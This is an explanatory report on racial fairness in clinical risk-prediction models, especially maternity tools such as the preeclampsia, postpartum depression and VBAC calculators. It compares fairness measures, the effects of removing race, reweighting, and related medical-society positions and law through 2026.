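A flagged woman is equally likely to have the condition in either group, and the model finds 60% of cases in each. Yet a healthy woman in group A is twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the other group. To lower group A's false-positive rate to 10.5% without changing its PPV, the model would have to find only 29% of the group's cases. If its sensitivity stayed at 60%, the PPV in group A would have to rise to 27%, and flagged women in group A would then be more likely to have the condition than flagged women in the other group.

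If two groups have different risks and the model makes mistakes, a model with equal sensitivity and equal positive predictive value (PPV) in both groups must have different false-positive rates. Requiring calibration creates similar conflicts, and *A Statistical Framework* cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that the common fairness criteria are generally incompatible.

The competing-risks model for preeclampsia detects a larger share of cases among Black women and flags them more often, so it fails the tests of equal sensitivity and equal selection. But a perfectly calibrated model could have the same gaps, so they don't prove that the competing-risks model exaggerates Black women's risk.

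### What happens to the measures when race is deleted

In another invented example, two groups of 2,000 women have observed risks of 6% and 3%. Half the women in each group have high blood pressure, which triples the risk. A model that uses race and blood pressure predicts every risk correctly. A model refitted without race can only predict the average risk across the two groups at each level of blood pressure.

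| Women (1,000 in each row) | Observed risk and estimate with race | Estimate without race |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high blood pressure | 9.0% | 6.75% |
| Group A, normal blood pressure | 3.0% | 2.25% |
| Group B, high blood pressure | 4.5% | 6.75% |
| Group B, normal blood pressure | 1.5% | 2.25% |

Without race, the average estimate is 4.5% in each group, 1.5 percentage points too low for group A and 1.5 points too high for group B. The errors are equal only because the groups are the same size; otherwise, the smaller group would have the larger error. For example, if group A made up a fifth of the women, the average estimate would be 3.6%, 2.4 points too low for group A and 0.6 points too high for group B.

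Despite this, three of the four measures can improve. At a risk threshold of 2.5%, the model with race flags everyone in group A and half of group B, with a sensitivity of 100% in group A and 75% in group B. The model without race flags half of each group, with a sensitivity of 75% in both and false-positive rates of 48% in group A and 49% in group B. Judged only by selection and error rates, it is almost perfectly fair. But it does not flag 1,000 women in group A whose 3% risk is above the threshold, and its PPV is 9% in group A and 4.5% in group B.

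Deleting race has had a similar effect in practice. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* compares versions of a calculator for urinary infections in children, a screening test meant to find at least 95% of cases. Sensitivity for Black children was closer to that for other children in the version without race. Comparing sensitivity is sensible for a screening test, but parents can't use it to judge whether the estimate for their child is right.

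The threshold determines who is affected by removing race from the model. In the invented example, a threshold of 4% would flag the same women with or without race as an input. At a threshold of 5%, removing race would not change who is flagged in group A, but it would flag an additional 1,000 women in group B whose real risk is 4.5%.

All of these measures use observed risk as the standard. When clinicians' decisions partly determine the outcome, as in a trial of labor after cesarean, a well-calibrated model's predictions reflect those decisions too.

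### Whether a high score brings help, surveillance or refusal

An error's cost depends on what staff do with the score. Liu and colleagues weigh the two kinds of error using net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced for comparing prediction models:

net benefit = [true alarms − false alarms × t / (1 − t)] / number of patients

Here t is the decision threshold. Someone who treats at a risk of 2.5% is implicitly willing to treat 39 women unnecessarily in order to treat one who needs it, so each false alarm counts as 1/39 of a case. In the example above, deleting race leaves 1,000 women in group A unflagged, of whom 30 will have the outcome. It also spares the group 970 false alarms, which count as about 25 cases. The net loss is equivalent to about 5 cases among the group's 2,000 women. It is small because the unflagged women's risk is just above the threshold. With a threshold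 of 5%, deleting race would cause a loss of about the same size in group B, through unnecessary treatment.

This calculation assumes that being flagged helps the women who need it. That is reasonable for low-dose aspirin, where a missed case usually matters more than an unnecessary tablet, so equal sensitivity deserves priority. In surveillance late in pregnancy, a high estimate can lead to repeated visits or an earlier birth, so a false alarm can do a healthy woman more harm, and the false-positive rate matters more.

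Women with high scores on the vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC) calculator were allowed to attempt a vaginal birth, and some hospitals refused women with low scores. Sensitivity here is the share of women able to deliver vaginally whom the calculator would have cleared for labor. Equal sensitivity across racial groups protects these women from refusal, while an equal false-positive rate protects women who would be cleared for labor and then need an unplanned cesarean.

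Calibration matters most when a treatment can help or harm depending on the patient's risk, as steroids for preterm infants appear to do. A model with equal error rates across groups could still overestimate one group's risk, which would expose infants to unnecessary harm, or underestimate it, which would deny them a benefit.

*KAISEN* recommends choosing a fairness measure based on the action that the score triggers. For a hospital's sepsis alarm, it gives priority to missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because each hour of delay lowers survival. For a model that predicts death in intensive care, a false alarm can also do serious harm by prompting doctors to talk with the family too early about limiting treatment.

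### Reweighting and separate thresholds

Deleting race is only one way to change how a model treats different groups. Another is reweighting, which makes some past patients count for more than others when developers fit the model. Each patient's weight is:

weight = (share of all patients in her group × share of all patients with her outcome) / share of all patients with both

In the example with risks of 6% and 3%, a woman in group A who had the outcome gets a weight of 0.75, and one in group B gets 1.5. In the weighted data, the outcome rate is 4.5% in both groups. Reweighting removes the difference in risk from the data before the model is trained. If the model still uses race, its estimates shift toward the overall rate, much as they would if developers deleted race and no other input made up for it.

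*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighting on 3,000 sets of simulated patients. When the higher-risk group made up 20% of patients and had a risk of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the others, reweighting raised the share of that group's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. That is about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. When the higher-risk group was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2 percentage points.

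The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1. But when the higher-risk group was the minority, about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of that group's cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the size of the gap would see an improvement with no apparent downside. The pattern appeared in all six types of model that Ionescu and colleagues tried, although one, a decision tree, started with almost no gap and developed one.

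Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalize a chosen error rate without changing the model's estimates. In *KAISEN*'s tests on simulated patients, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group's estimates made them more accurate but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs. Although the data were artificial, this result is expected mathematically because accurate estimates do not necessarily produce equal error rates.

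When a model's risk estimates are wrong for a group, the obvious remedy is to recalibrate the model for that group. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in adult intensive care, found an average calibration gap of 2.4 percentage points among Black patients and a gap of 3.0 points in the opposite direction among patients of other or unknown race. It recommends recalibrating the model for both groups before anyone uses it.

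Both remedies require staff or software to know the patient's race when the model is used. A higher threshold for Black women has the same effect on who gets treatment as a race term that lowers their estimates. A hospital that deletes race from a formula and then sets thresholds by race still uses race at a later step, so any rule against using race would have to cover thresholds too.

### Deleting race from postpartum depression models

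The most direct comparisons between removing race and other corrections for bias come from research on postpartum depression. Park and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 600,000 women covered by Medicaid, the American insurance program for people with low incomes, according to HealthExec's *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare*. They built models to predict postpartum depression and the use of mental health services, then compared results for Black and White women. The figures in the table come from a review by Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022), *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*.

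| Predicted outcome | Correction | Black women's selection rate ÷ White women's | Black women's sensitivity minus White women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | None | 0.31 | −19 points |
| Postpartum depression | Race deleted | 0.61 | −5 points |
| Postpartum depression | Reweighting | 0.79 | +2 points |
| Use of mental health services | None | 0.45 | −11 points |
| Use of mental health services | Race deleted | 0.63 | −4 points |
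| Use of mental health services | Reweighting | 0.85 | −2 points |

The original model flagged Black women for depression less than a third as often as White women. Deleting race closed much of this gap in selection rates, and reweighting closed more. Park and colleagues also tried a "prejudice remover", which penalizes a model during fitting if its predictions depend on race. It narrowed the gap in selection rates but lowered accuracy and widened the gap in sensitivity.

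Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they prepared a depression model for use at an academic medical center. The model was a logistic regression with 32 inputs, including race. They tested five corrections on the center's records from 2019 and 2020 and on records from a wider research network, nearly 55,300 deliveries in all. The table compares non-White with White women at a threshold of 30%.

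| Records | Ratio of recorded depression rates | Ratio of selection rates with race | Race deleted and model refitted | Race deleted and reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical center, 2019 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Medical center, 2020 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Research network | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

Deleting race barely changed sensitivity, which stayed at 94% or 95% in the 2019 and network data and fell from 97% to 94% in the 2020 data. The three versions with reweighting had much lower sensitivity, between 64% and 73%. Partly for that reason, Liu and colleagues chose to delete race and refit the model. The hospital's reviewers had also doubted that doctors would know what to do with a warning that listed race among its main causes.

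The selection rates in the table largely follow the recorded rates of depression, whether or not the model includes race. In 2019, non-White women had a recorded diagnosis about half as often as White women, and the model without race flagged them about half as often. Reweighting had almost no additional effect once race was removed, perhaps because the model could respond to the weights only through other inputs correlated with race.

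Setting the race inputs to zero without refitting the model brought the 2019 selection rates closer together, with a ratio of 0.62. But the PPV for non-White women was then 14.5 percentage points lower than for White women, a gap outside the limit Liu and colleagues had set. With race in the model, it had been 5 points higher.

The two studies differ in their patients as well as their methods. Park and colleagues studied women on Medicaid, while the medical center's patients included many with private insurance. Liu and colleagues combined Asian, Black and other women into one group, and only 7% of the 2019 patients were Black. A model could perform badly for Black women without changing the group's averages much.

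### When the recorded outcome is unequal

Audits like these treat a diagnosis as the truth, but a woman can be depressed without a diagnosis. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 women each include 150 with postpartum depression. Doctors diagnose 120 of them in the first group and 60 in the second. A model flags 60% of the women with a diagnosis and 10% of everyone else, including the undiagnosed women with depression.

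| Invented example | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity according to the records | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate according to the records | 10% | 10% |
| Depressed women flagged, diagnosed or not | 75 of 150 | 45 of 150 |
| Real sensitivity | 50% | 30% |

An auditor using the records would find no difference between the groups in either error rate. The estimates could also be perfectly calibrated to the records, at 12% and 6%, even though the real rate was 15% in both groups. Adding more patients would not help, because diagnoses would be missing from the larger dataset too.

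There is good reason to suspect this problem in postpartum depression. *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* describes a study of 655 women in which Black women's adjusted odds of early depressive symptoms were 2.16 times those of White women. *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders* links survey answers from Medicaid enrollees in Michigan to their insurance claims. Among enrollees who reported symptoms, Black women were less likely than White women to have a diagnosis.

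The records also change as screening improves. *Trends in Postpartum Depression by Race, Ethnicity, and Prepregnancy Body Mass Index* reports that recorded depression rose from 9.4% in 2010 to 19.0% in 2021. It rose by 280% among Asian and Pacific Islander women and by 140% among Black women. Some of the increase may be real, but if much of it reflects better screening, models based on older records were fitted to rates that were too low, especially for these groups.

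*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) predicted questionnaire results rather than diagnoses. It used records of 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that screens every woman after a live birth. The odds of a positive result were 1.38 to 1.47 times as high for patients from racial and ethnic minorities as for non-Hispanic White patients, depending on the questionnaire.

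The bias reversed direction. Without any correction, the models flagged minority patients an average of 24 percentage points more often than White patients, and their rate of missed cases was 18 points lower for minority patients. The models seem to have exaggerated the difference between groups, because an odds ratio of 1.47 can't correspond to a gap of more than 10 points in actual outcome rates. They also ranked patients poorly, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64. Liu and colleagues' model had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.97, but it predicted recorded diagnoses partly from earlier mental health records, and both the diagnoses and the records depend on who gets care.

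Reweighting reduced the gap in selection rates from 24 points to 2. Whether reweighting made the models fairer depends on how common depression really is in each group. In Park and colleagues' data, where Black women had fewer recorded cases, it raised the number of Black women flagged and may have partly corrected for missed diagnoses. In Wong and colleagues' data, it lowered the number of minority patients flagged, although they had screened positive more often. For preeclampsia, where Black women's recorded risk is higher, reweighting would probably make a model miss more of their cases.

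Even these questionnaire results may understate the risk for low-income Black women. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which this group reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. Still, choosing a better outcome to predict can improve fairness more than adjusting a model fitted to a poor one. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes an insurance algorithm that used predicted future costs to decide which patients needed extra care, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. When researchers changed the predicted outcome from cost to illness, the share of Black patients who could benefit increased significantly.

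### Preeclampsia models and the 1.31 ratio

Preeclampsia is less likely to be missed than depression, because prenatal visits routinely include a blood pressure check. Lin and colleagues used data on 1,857 women from nuMoM2b, an American study of first pregnancies. Of these women, 329 developed severe preeclampsia or eclampsia (seizures caused by preeclampsia). The model's false-positive rate was 1.31 times as high for Black women as for White women, which they considered too high under the four-fifths rule, whose upper limit is 1.25. Changing the threshold for Black women reduced the ratio to 1.14.

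The original model's false-positive ratio of 1.31 doesn't support Lin and colleagues' claim that the model was biased against Black women. Black women made up 20.9% of those with severe preeclampsia and 13.8% of those without it, so their odds of the condition were about 1.65 times those of other women. By the formula above, a model with the same sensitivity and PPV in both groups would have a higher false-positive ratio, about 1.65.

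Raising the threshold for Black women usually means missing more cases among them, and never means missing fewer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a missed case can seriously harm mother and baby, but argue that the stress, expense and possible mistreatment from a false alarm matter too. The case for raising the threshold is stronger if flagged women receive intrusive care than if they receive only aspirin.

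They also looked for the cause of the gap. Balancing the data did not remove it, and they then suspected differences in body mass index and placental growth factor. Because several of the main inputs are correlated, they changed the threshold instead of adjusting each input by race.

*Development and validation of an interpretable longitudinal preeclampsia risk prediction* (Eberhard, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found no significant differences in sensitivity among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian women, or between women with public and private insurance. The study used records of 101,357 deliveries at three hospitals in New England. It defined preeclampsia mainly from blood pressure readings and laboratory results, after finding that only 69.1% of patients with a billing code for it had the condition.

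This is encouraging evidence about missed cases, but it doesn't test false alarms or calibration. Preeclampsia affected 10.9% of the Black women and 5.4% of the White women. If the model had the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in both groups, the false-positive rate would be more than twice as high for Black women. If it instead had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both groups, flagged Black women would have a much higher risk than flagged White women. Equal sensitivity is compatible with both cases, which would need different corrections.

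The finding may also not hold elsewhere. At 14 weeks, the AUC of the main type of model fell from 0.76 at the hospitals that supplied its data to 0.64 in nuMoM2b. A model that ranks patients less well in a new population can have new gaps between groups there.

### Small groups can hide large gaps

A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equality when a group has few cases. *P-WIN deployment* reports on a model that warns staff when a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate. The model detected 83% of these events among White patients and 57% among Black patients. The p-value was 0.07, and the paper concludes that the model was fair across demographic groups. But the interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the data are compatible with a model that misses most events among Black children. With a gap of 26 points, more data are needed before anyone describes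 the model as fair.

*KAISEN* points out that the relevant sample size for sensitivity is the number of patients in the smaller group who had the outcome. Even Eberhard and colleagues' audit had limited precision. Their test data at 14 weeks included about 1,080 women who developed preeclampsia, of whom roughly 200 were probably Black. At that size, an observed gap in sensitivity between Black and White women would have to reach 7 or 8 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the audit would miss a true gap of 10 points about a quarter of the time.

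Auditors can avoid false reassurance by reporting each group's cases, error rates and confidence intervals, and by setting in advance the largest gap they would accept. If the confidence interval for the gap extends beyond that limit, the audit has not shown that the model is fair. *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors* (2026) similarly labels small groups as underpowered and makes no strong claims about fairness for them.

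### Few developers publish these measures

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. None reported a fairness measure. Some compared AUCs between groups, but an AUC can't replace a fairness measure because it measures only ranking. Lack of data is part of the reason fairness measures were missing. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers that recorded race or ethnicity, 13 had study populations in which one group made up more than half.

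Huang and colleagues searched for studies that had tested clinical machine-learning models for racial bias and found only 12 by September 2021. Eight concluded that bias was present, and nine used a single fairness measure. Only one examined a model in routine clinical use. The proportion that found bias is weak evidence of how common bias is in clinical models, because researchers may be more likely to test a model they already suspect, or to publish when they find a problem.

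*Racial Disparities and the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Maternal Mortality* (dos Santos, Njoku and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies on artificial intelligence and deaths from high blood pressure or hemorrhage. Many of the models had AUCs above 0.95, but few used racial variables or had been tested in racially diverse populations. In newborn care, no published study appears to report the 2022 lung disease estimator's calibration or error rates by race.

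## Arguments and rules on whether race should be an input

Fairness measures can show what each group gains or loses when developers remove race from a model, but not whether the gains justify the losses. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, trace much of the dispute to two different goals, improving the individual patient's health and eliminating racial disparities across society. A policy that serves one goal can set back the other, so people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about whether to include race.

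### The case for using all the information

Manski and colleagues assume that a clinician wants the best expected outcome for each patient. If a characteristic changes the probability of illness, knowing it can improve the clinician's choice but can't make it worse. The reason for the link doesn't matter, so race need not be biological or a cause of anything. They conclude that removing race generally makes care worse for patients of every race.

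An example shows how every group could lose. Suppose a preventive drug does more good than harm for women whose risk is above 4%, and two groups of equal size have the following risks.

| Invented example | Risk in group A | Risk in group B | Estimate without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 35 | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Women aged 35 or over | 6% | 3% | 4.5% |

With race in the model, clinicians treat all of group A and nobody in group B. Without it, they treat the older women in both groups. Average health then falls in both groups, because younger women in group A miss a drug that would help them on balance and older women in group B take one that does them more harm than good.

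But the losses are fairly small because these risks are close to the threshold. Under the net-benefit formula, leaving 1,000 younger women in group A untreated is a loss equivalent to about 10 cases, although 50 of the women will have the outcome. Harvard Kennedy School reports that in Soroush Saghafian's research on breast cancer, lung cancer and cardiovascular disease, race improved the predictions but benefited patients less than people tend to think. The small losses near the threshold may help explain this finding.

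Manski has challenged critics of using race to explain why clinicians may use a patient's other characteristics but not race, and why the social benefit of omitting race outweighs the harm to care. In 2022, Briggs argued against using race. He concedes that the best decisions require every input associated with the outcome, but says race differs from other inputs because it stands in for many causes, often social ones, and because medicine's use of racial categories may be biased.

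Manski and colleagues try to answer this objection by dividing time into two periods. In the first, society can prevent illness by tackling poverty, discrimination and other causes. In the second, clinicians treat the people who have become ill. They argue that even if racism caused all of the difference in risk, a clinician would still do best by using everything known about the patient, and that efforts to reduce disparities belong in the first period.

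This works well for a single decision, but a decision in one pregnancy can help create the unequal conditions of the next. A woman whose low score leads to a second cesarean enters her third pregnancy with a riskier history. A clinician could consider those later risks when choosing a treatment, but the VBAC score doesn't include them.

### What the argument assumes

The argument requires probabilities accurate for the patients in the clinic. The Hispanic term in the 2007 VBAC equation did not fit later patients, so using it misinformed clinicians. Manski and colleagues' theorem concerns true probabilities, but a fitted model supplies only estimates, which are least reliable for small groups.

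The model must also predict the right outcome. A woman deciding whether to attempt labor wants to know whether she can give birth safely, but the records used to build the calculator show only whether staff ended each labor with a cesarean. If a diagnosis goes unrecorded more often in one racial group, as seems likely for postpartum depression, adding race can improve a model's predictions of recorded diagnoses while making it worse at finding the women who are ill.

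Finally, the threshold must reflect the patient's interests. A hospital that refuses a trial of labor to any woman whose predicted chance of vaginal birth is below 60% may be protecting itself from a lawsuit or saving on surgical staff. A more accurate prediction doesn't help her if the hospital uses it for such purposes. Aspirin screening comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because blood pressure readings help define the outcome and the drug is cheap and seldom harmful. Hospitals that enforced VBAC cut-offs were the furthest from meeting them.

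### A urinary infection calculator with and without race

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* evaluates UTICalc by the consequences of its estimates. UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary infection in children under two who have a fever. If the risk is above 2%, it recommends collecting urine with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. If a second estimate based on the urine test is above 5%, it recommends antibiotics. The first version used race and estimated a lower risk for Black children. The 2022 version replaced race with earlier urinary infections and how long the fever had lasted.

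| Children | Catheter newly recommended | Catheter no longer recommended | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27 | 7 | 78 |
| Other | 8 | 35 | 137 |

The new version changed the recommendation for 77 of the 292 children, about a quarter. But the average value of the results, on a scale where higher is better, was 0.9504 with race and 0.9499 without it. The new version recommended catheters for more Black children and fewer other children, and the gains and losses almost canceled out.

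This result weakens the practical case for using race as an input more than the theoretical one. The developers lost almost nothing by removing race, but they replaced it with two direct measurements, so the study can't show what removing race alone would have done. The researchers also based their values on the dollar costs that an insurer or family might pay, which may leave out a child's pain. The gap in average value between Black and other children narrowed from 0.015 to 0.007. The paper reports a p-value of 0.44 for this change, which is hard to reconcile with the reported standard deviation of 0.0027, so the effect on equality remains unclear.

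An intermediate version from 2020 kept race but displayed an alert when race had determined the recommendation. The same feature in a preeclampsia calculator would show clinicians which women qualify for aspirin only because of their recorded ethnicity.

### Three questions for any race correction

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020), the best-known case against race terms, argues that many adjustments can direct attention and resources toward White patients. A heart failure score adds three points for patients who aren't Black, so Black patients look less likely to die and may get less specialist care. A heart surgery calculator raises the estimated risk for Black patients, which could steer them away from an operation they need. Changing a low-risk patient's race from White to Black raises the estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%. That is a relative increase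 of nearly 20%, but only about one extra predicted death in 1,000 operations, too few to justify withholding surgery.

Vyas and colleagues propose judging any race correction by whether robust evidence supports it, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities.

The old VBAC calculator does badly on all three questions. Later data did not support its Hispanic term, nobody had established a mechanism, and lower scores could discourage vaginal birth among women from groups that already had higher cesarean rates. Preeclampsia screening does better, because many studies find a higher risk among Black women, both social and inherited mechanisms are plausible, and the race term brings Black women more preventive care. For lung disease in preterm infants, the third question has no clear answer, because steroids can help or harm depending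 on an infant's true risk.

Manski and colleagues would reject the second question, since a forecast can be accurate without a known mechanism. But knowing the mechanism gives developers a reason to expect a coefficient to hold in another city or decade.

Vyas and colleagues also found that the developers of the VBAC model chose inputs inconsistently, keeping race but leaving out marital status and type of insurance, which also predicted success in the data. If predictive information were the only reason for including race, the other two should have been included as well. Manski and colleagues could consistently answer that the developers should have used all three, but few clinicians would want to tell an unmarried woman that her marital status had lowered her score.

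When the cause of a racial difference is uncertain, Vyas and colleagues would favor the practice that may reduce inequities over the one that may worsen them. This is reasonable when the evidence favors neither practice, but it can't replace an estimate of harm to patients. Defenders of the old kidney function equation warned that removing race could lead doctors to overdiagnose and overtreat Black patients, which would harm the people the change was meant to help.

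### Inequality presented as biology

A clinician who sees a Black woman's predicted chance of a vaginal birth fall by 16 points, with no explanation, may conclude that her pelvis is the reason. Jones argues in The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine* that doctors' use of race sets a "pernicious precedent" by encouraging people to think that race is real and to use it more widely.

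For example, laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and one standard equation multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients. A result that would be 18 for anyone else became 22, which made the kidneys look healthier. Defenders of the multiplier suggested that Black people are more muscular and therefore release more creatinine. Vyas and colleagues report that later analyses cast doubt on this explanation, but the multiplier was still standard in 2020.

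The US Preventive Services Task Force tries to prevent such a misreading with a footnote that attributes its race item to social factors, but busy clinicians can easily miss a footnote, and software may not display it. Removing race has a similar risk. If two groups have different outcomes, a formula that gives them the same estimate can hide the difference from the people who could act on it. Kanis and colleagues make this argument for a fracture calculator that has separate American versions for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian patients. They argue that accurate risk estimates help researchers expose undertreatment by showing how many people at a given risk go untreated in each group.

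### Treating a patient as a category

Some patients object to race terms even when the estimate is accurate. They want a doctor to judge them as individuals, but a race term applies the same adjustment to a well-off Black lawyer and a homeless Black teenager. However, every forecast puts people into categories. A model that includes age, for example, will raise a 36-year-old's estimated risk because of her age even if she is healthier than most 25-year-olds.

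There are better reasons to treat race differently from age. Age means the same thing everywhere, while racial categories vary by country and by who fills in the form. Institutions have also used race to deny people care, homes and jobs, so a patient has good reason to be suspicious when it lowers her score. Manski lists offense among the arguments against using race and asks whether avoiding offense is worth less accurate care. But offense can also affect health, since a woman may stop trusting her midwife or skip appointments because of a race question. That harm should count against the benefit of a better estimate, but no study of the maternity calculators has measured it.

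### Race-conscious care

Many critics want clinicians to be "race-conscious", which means paying attention to how racism affects a patient instead of using her race to predict how her body works. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends this approach in a guide for hospitals that are removing race from their tools. The guide advises clinicians to base each patient's care on the most relevant clinical and social factors rather than on broad racial categories. In a maternity clinic, that could mean asking whether a woman has had trouble getting appointments, or checking whether staff ended her first labor too early.

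This addresses causes more directly than a race term does, and it gives staff something to act on. It is less developed as a way to calculate risk, because the available measures of deprivation and discrimination are crude or often missing. A hospital can adopt race-conscious counseling now, but none of the three main tools yet has a formula that measures racism well enough to replace race.

Manski and Mullahy told The EDU Ledger that medicine will need race only until researchers can measure what it stands for, such as exposure to pollution. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, and their remaining disagreement is about what to do until then.

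### A new formula moves benefits and burdens

Changing a formula rarely helps everyone in a group, because people use the same number for different purposes. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show this for lung function. A race-specific equation sets a lower normal value for Black adults, so a given breath test result looks healthier. That can delay a diagnosis, but it can also help a job applicant qualify. In 1978, the US workplace safety agency required a racial adjustment for cotton workers to prevent discrimination against Black applicants.

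The race-free equations reverse these effects. A Black firefighter with damaged lungs becomes more likely to get a diagnosis and disability payments, but also to fail a fitness test or appear too ill for lung cancer surgery. White patients appear slightly healthier, so some lose a diagnosis or a payment.

Kidney equations involve a similar trade-off. Without the race multiplier, Black patients reach the transplant list sooner. But Manski and colleagues cite research in which race-adjusted estimates allowed more Black patients to take metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid when kidney function looks poor. Other researchers warned that lower estimates could reduce chemotherapy doses or disqualify Black people from donating a kidney.

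The same maternity model can also inform different decisions. A high estimate from the competing-risks model for preeclampsia can qualify a woman for aspirin early in pregnancy and for an earlier delivery near the end. A higher estimate may benefit her at 12 weeks but harm her at 36. A developer could therefore reasonably keep race in one version of the model and remove it from the other, after testing each against the decision it supports.

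### American law in December 2026

The main American rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The definition in the Federal Register (2024) covers formulas, calculators and flowcharts as well as artificial intelligence, so it includes both a VBAC calculator and a printed aspirin checklist. The hospitals, clinicians and insurers that use a tool are responsible for complying, even if someone else developed it.

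The rule does not prohibit race as an input, but since May 2025 it has required users to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health care organizations, suggests asking vendors what inputs a tool uses, testing whether its output changes with race, auditing its results and letting staff override the tool. The office would expect more from a large hospital than from a small practice. It also considers the use of race "more suspect" than the use of age, which more often has a clinical justification.

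The letter's main example is the old kidney equation. A hospital could replace it, or keep it and make sure patients marked "Black" don't get fewer referrals than they would have if marked "non-Black". The same reasoning would have applied to a hospital that used the 2007 VBAC equation with a cut-off, since changing the race entry could change whether a woman was allowed to labor.

Preeclampsia screening is a harder case. A woman recorded as Black gets more care, while a White woman with the same history may get no aspirin. HHS permits tools that identify and address health disparities, but only if their use isn't prohibited discrimination, which doesn't settle whether using race in this screening is allowed. A hospital could avoid the problem by offering aspirin to every woman with one moderate risk factor, but it would then treat many more women.

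In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity, but not the section on decision tools. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

The second change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programs. In July 2026, HHS ended liability under its Title VI regulations for "disparate impact", which occurs when a practice applies the same rule to everyone but has unequal effects. HHS will now act only against intentional discrimination, although it can still use statistical gaps as evidence of intent.

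HHS's removal of disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations matters more for formulas without race than for race terms. A race term treats patients differently by design, while a race-neutral VBAC score that is lower on average for Black women because of their blood pressure would raise a question of disparate impact. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI. Section 1557 also follows a disparate-impact model, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights*. But a 2025 executive order tells agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever possible, so federal action against a race-neutral calculator looks unlikely.

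LeadingAge also reports that HHS deleted a provision that let funded programs give special consideration to race to reach groups they had served poorly. A hospital could no longer rely on that provision to defend its aspirin checklist as a way to reach underserved Black women.

### British and European law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 bars service providers from treating people less favorably because of race. It also requires public bodies, including National Health Service hospitals, to consider how their policies affect different racial groups. British hospitals still use the Fetal Medicine Foundation's model, which includes ethnicity. European Union data protection law classes ethnic origin as sensitive information. Hospitals may process it for care, but they need a specific legal basis, which can complicate both auditing by ethnic group and using ethnicity in a formula.

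### Medical societies and hospital coalitions

The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has supported calculators for vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC) that leave out race, but its preeclampsia guidance counts being Black as a risk factor. These positions are compatible if race should be included when it gives women more options and left out when it gives them fewer. Adibi and Sadatsafavi examined seven documents from medical societies, including the college's VBAC advisory. None used formal fairness criteria or cited the research on them, so the documents did not specify which kinds of error the changes should equalize.

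In 2022, the American Academy of Pediatrics called for an end to race-based medicine. The American Medical Association has asked for an end to the "misuse" of race in algorithms, according to Medical Xpress (2024). That wording does not rule out uses that treat race as a social category. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a review by the health policy research group KFF, describes how a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

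A specialty society's statement does not by itself change the software a hospital uses. The California Health Care Foundation notes that clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and insurers share responsibility for these tools, which makes coordinated action difficult. Local coalitions have tried to get competing hospitals to act together.

In Philadelphia, twelve health systems agreed to remove race from four tools, which cover kidney function, lung function, VBAC and anemia in pregnancy. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list after the change. DELCO Today adds that 63 of them received a transplant during 2023. These patients benefited, but donor kidneys are scarce, so others presumably waited longer. Neither report gives comparable results for the two maternity tools.

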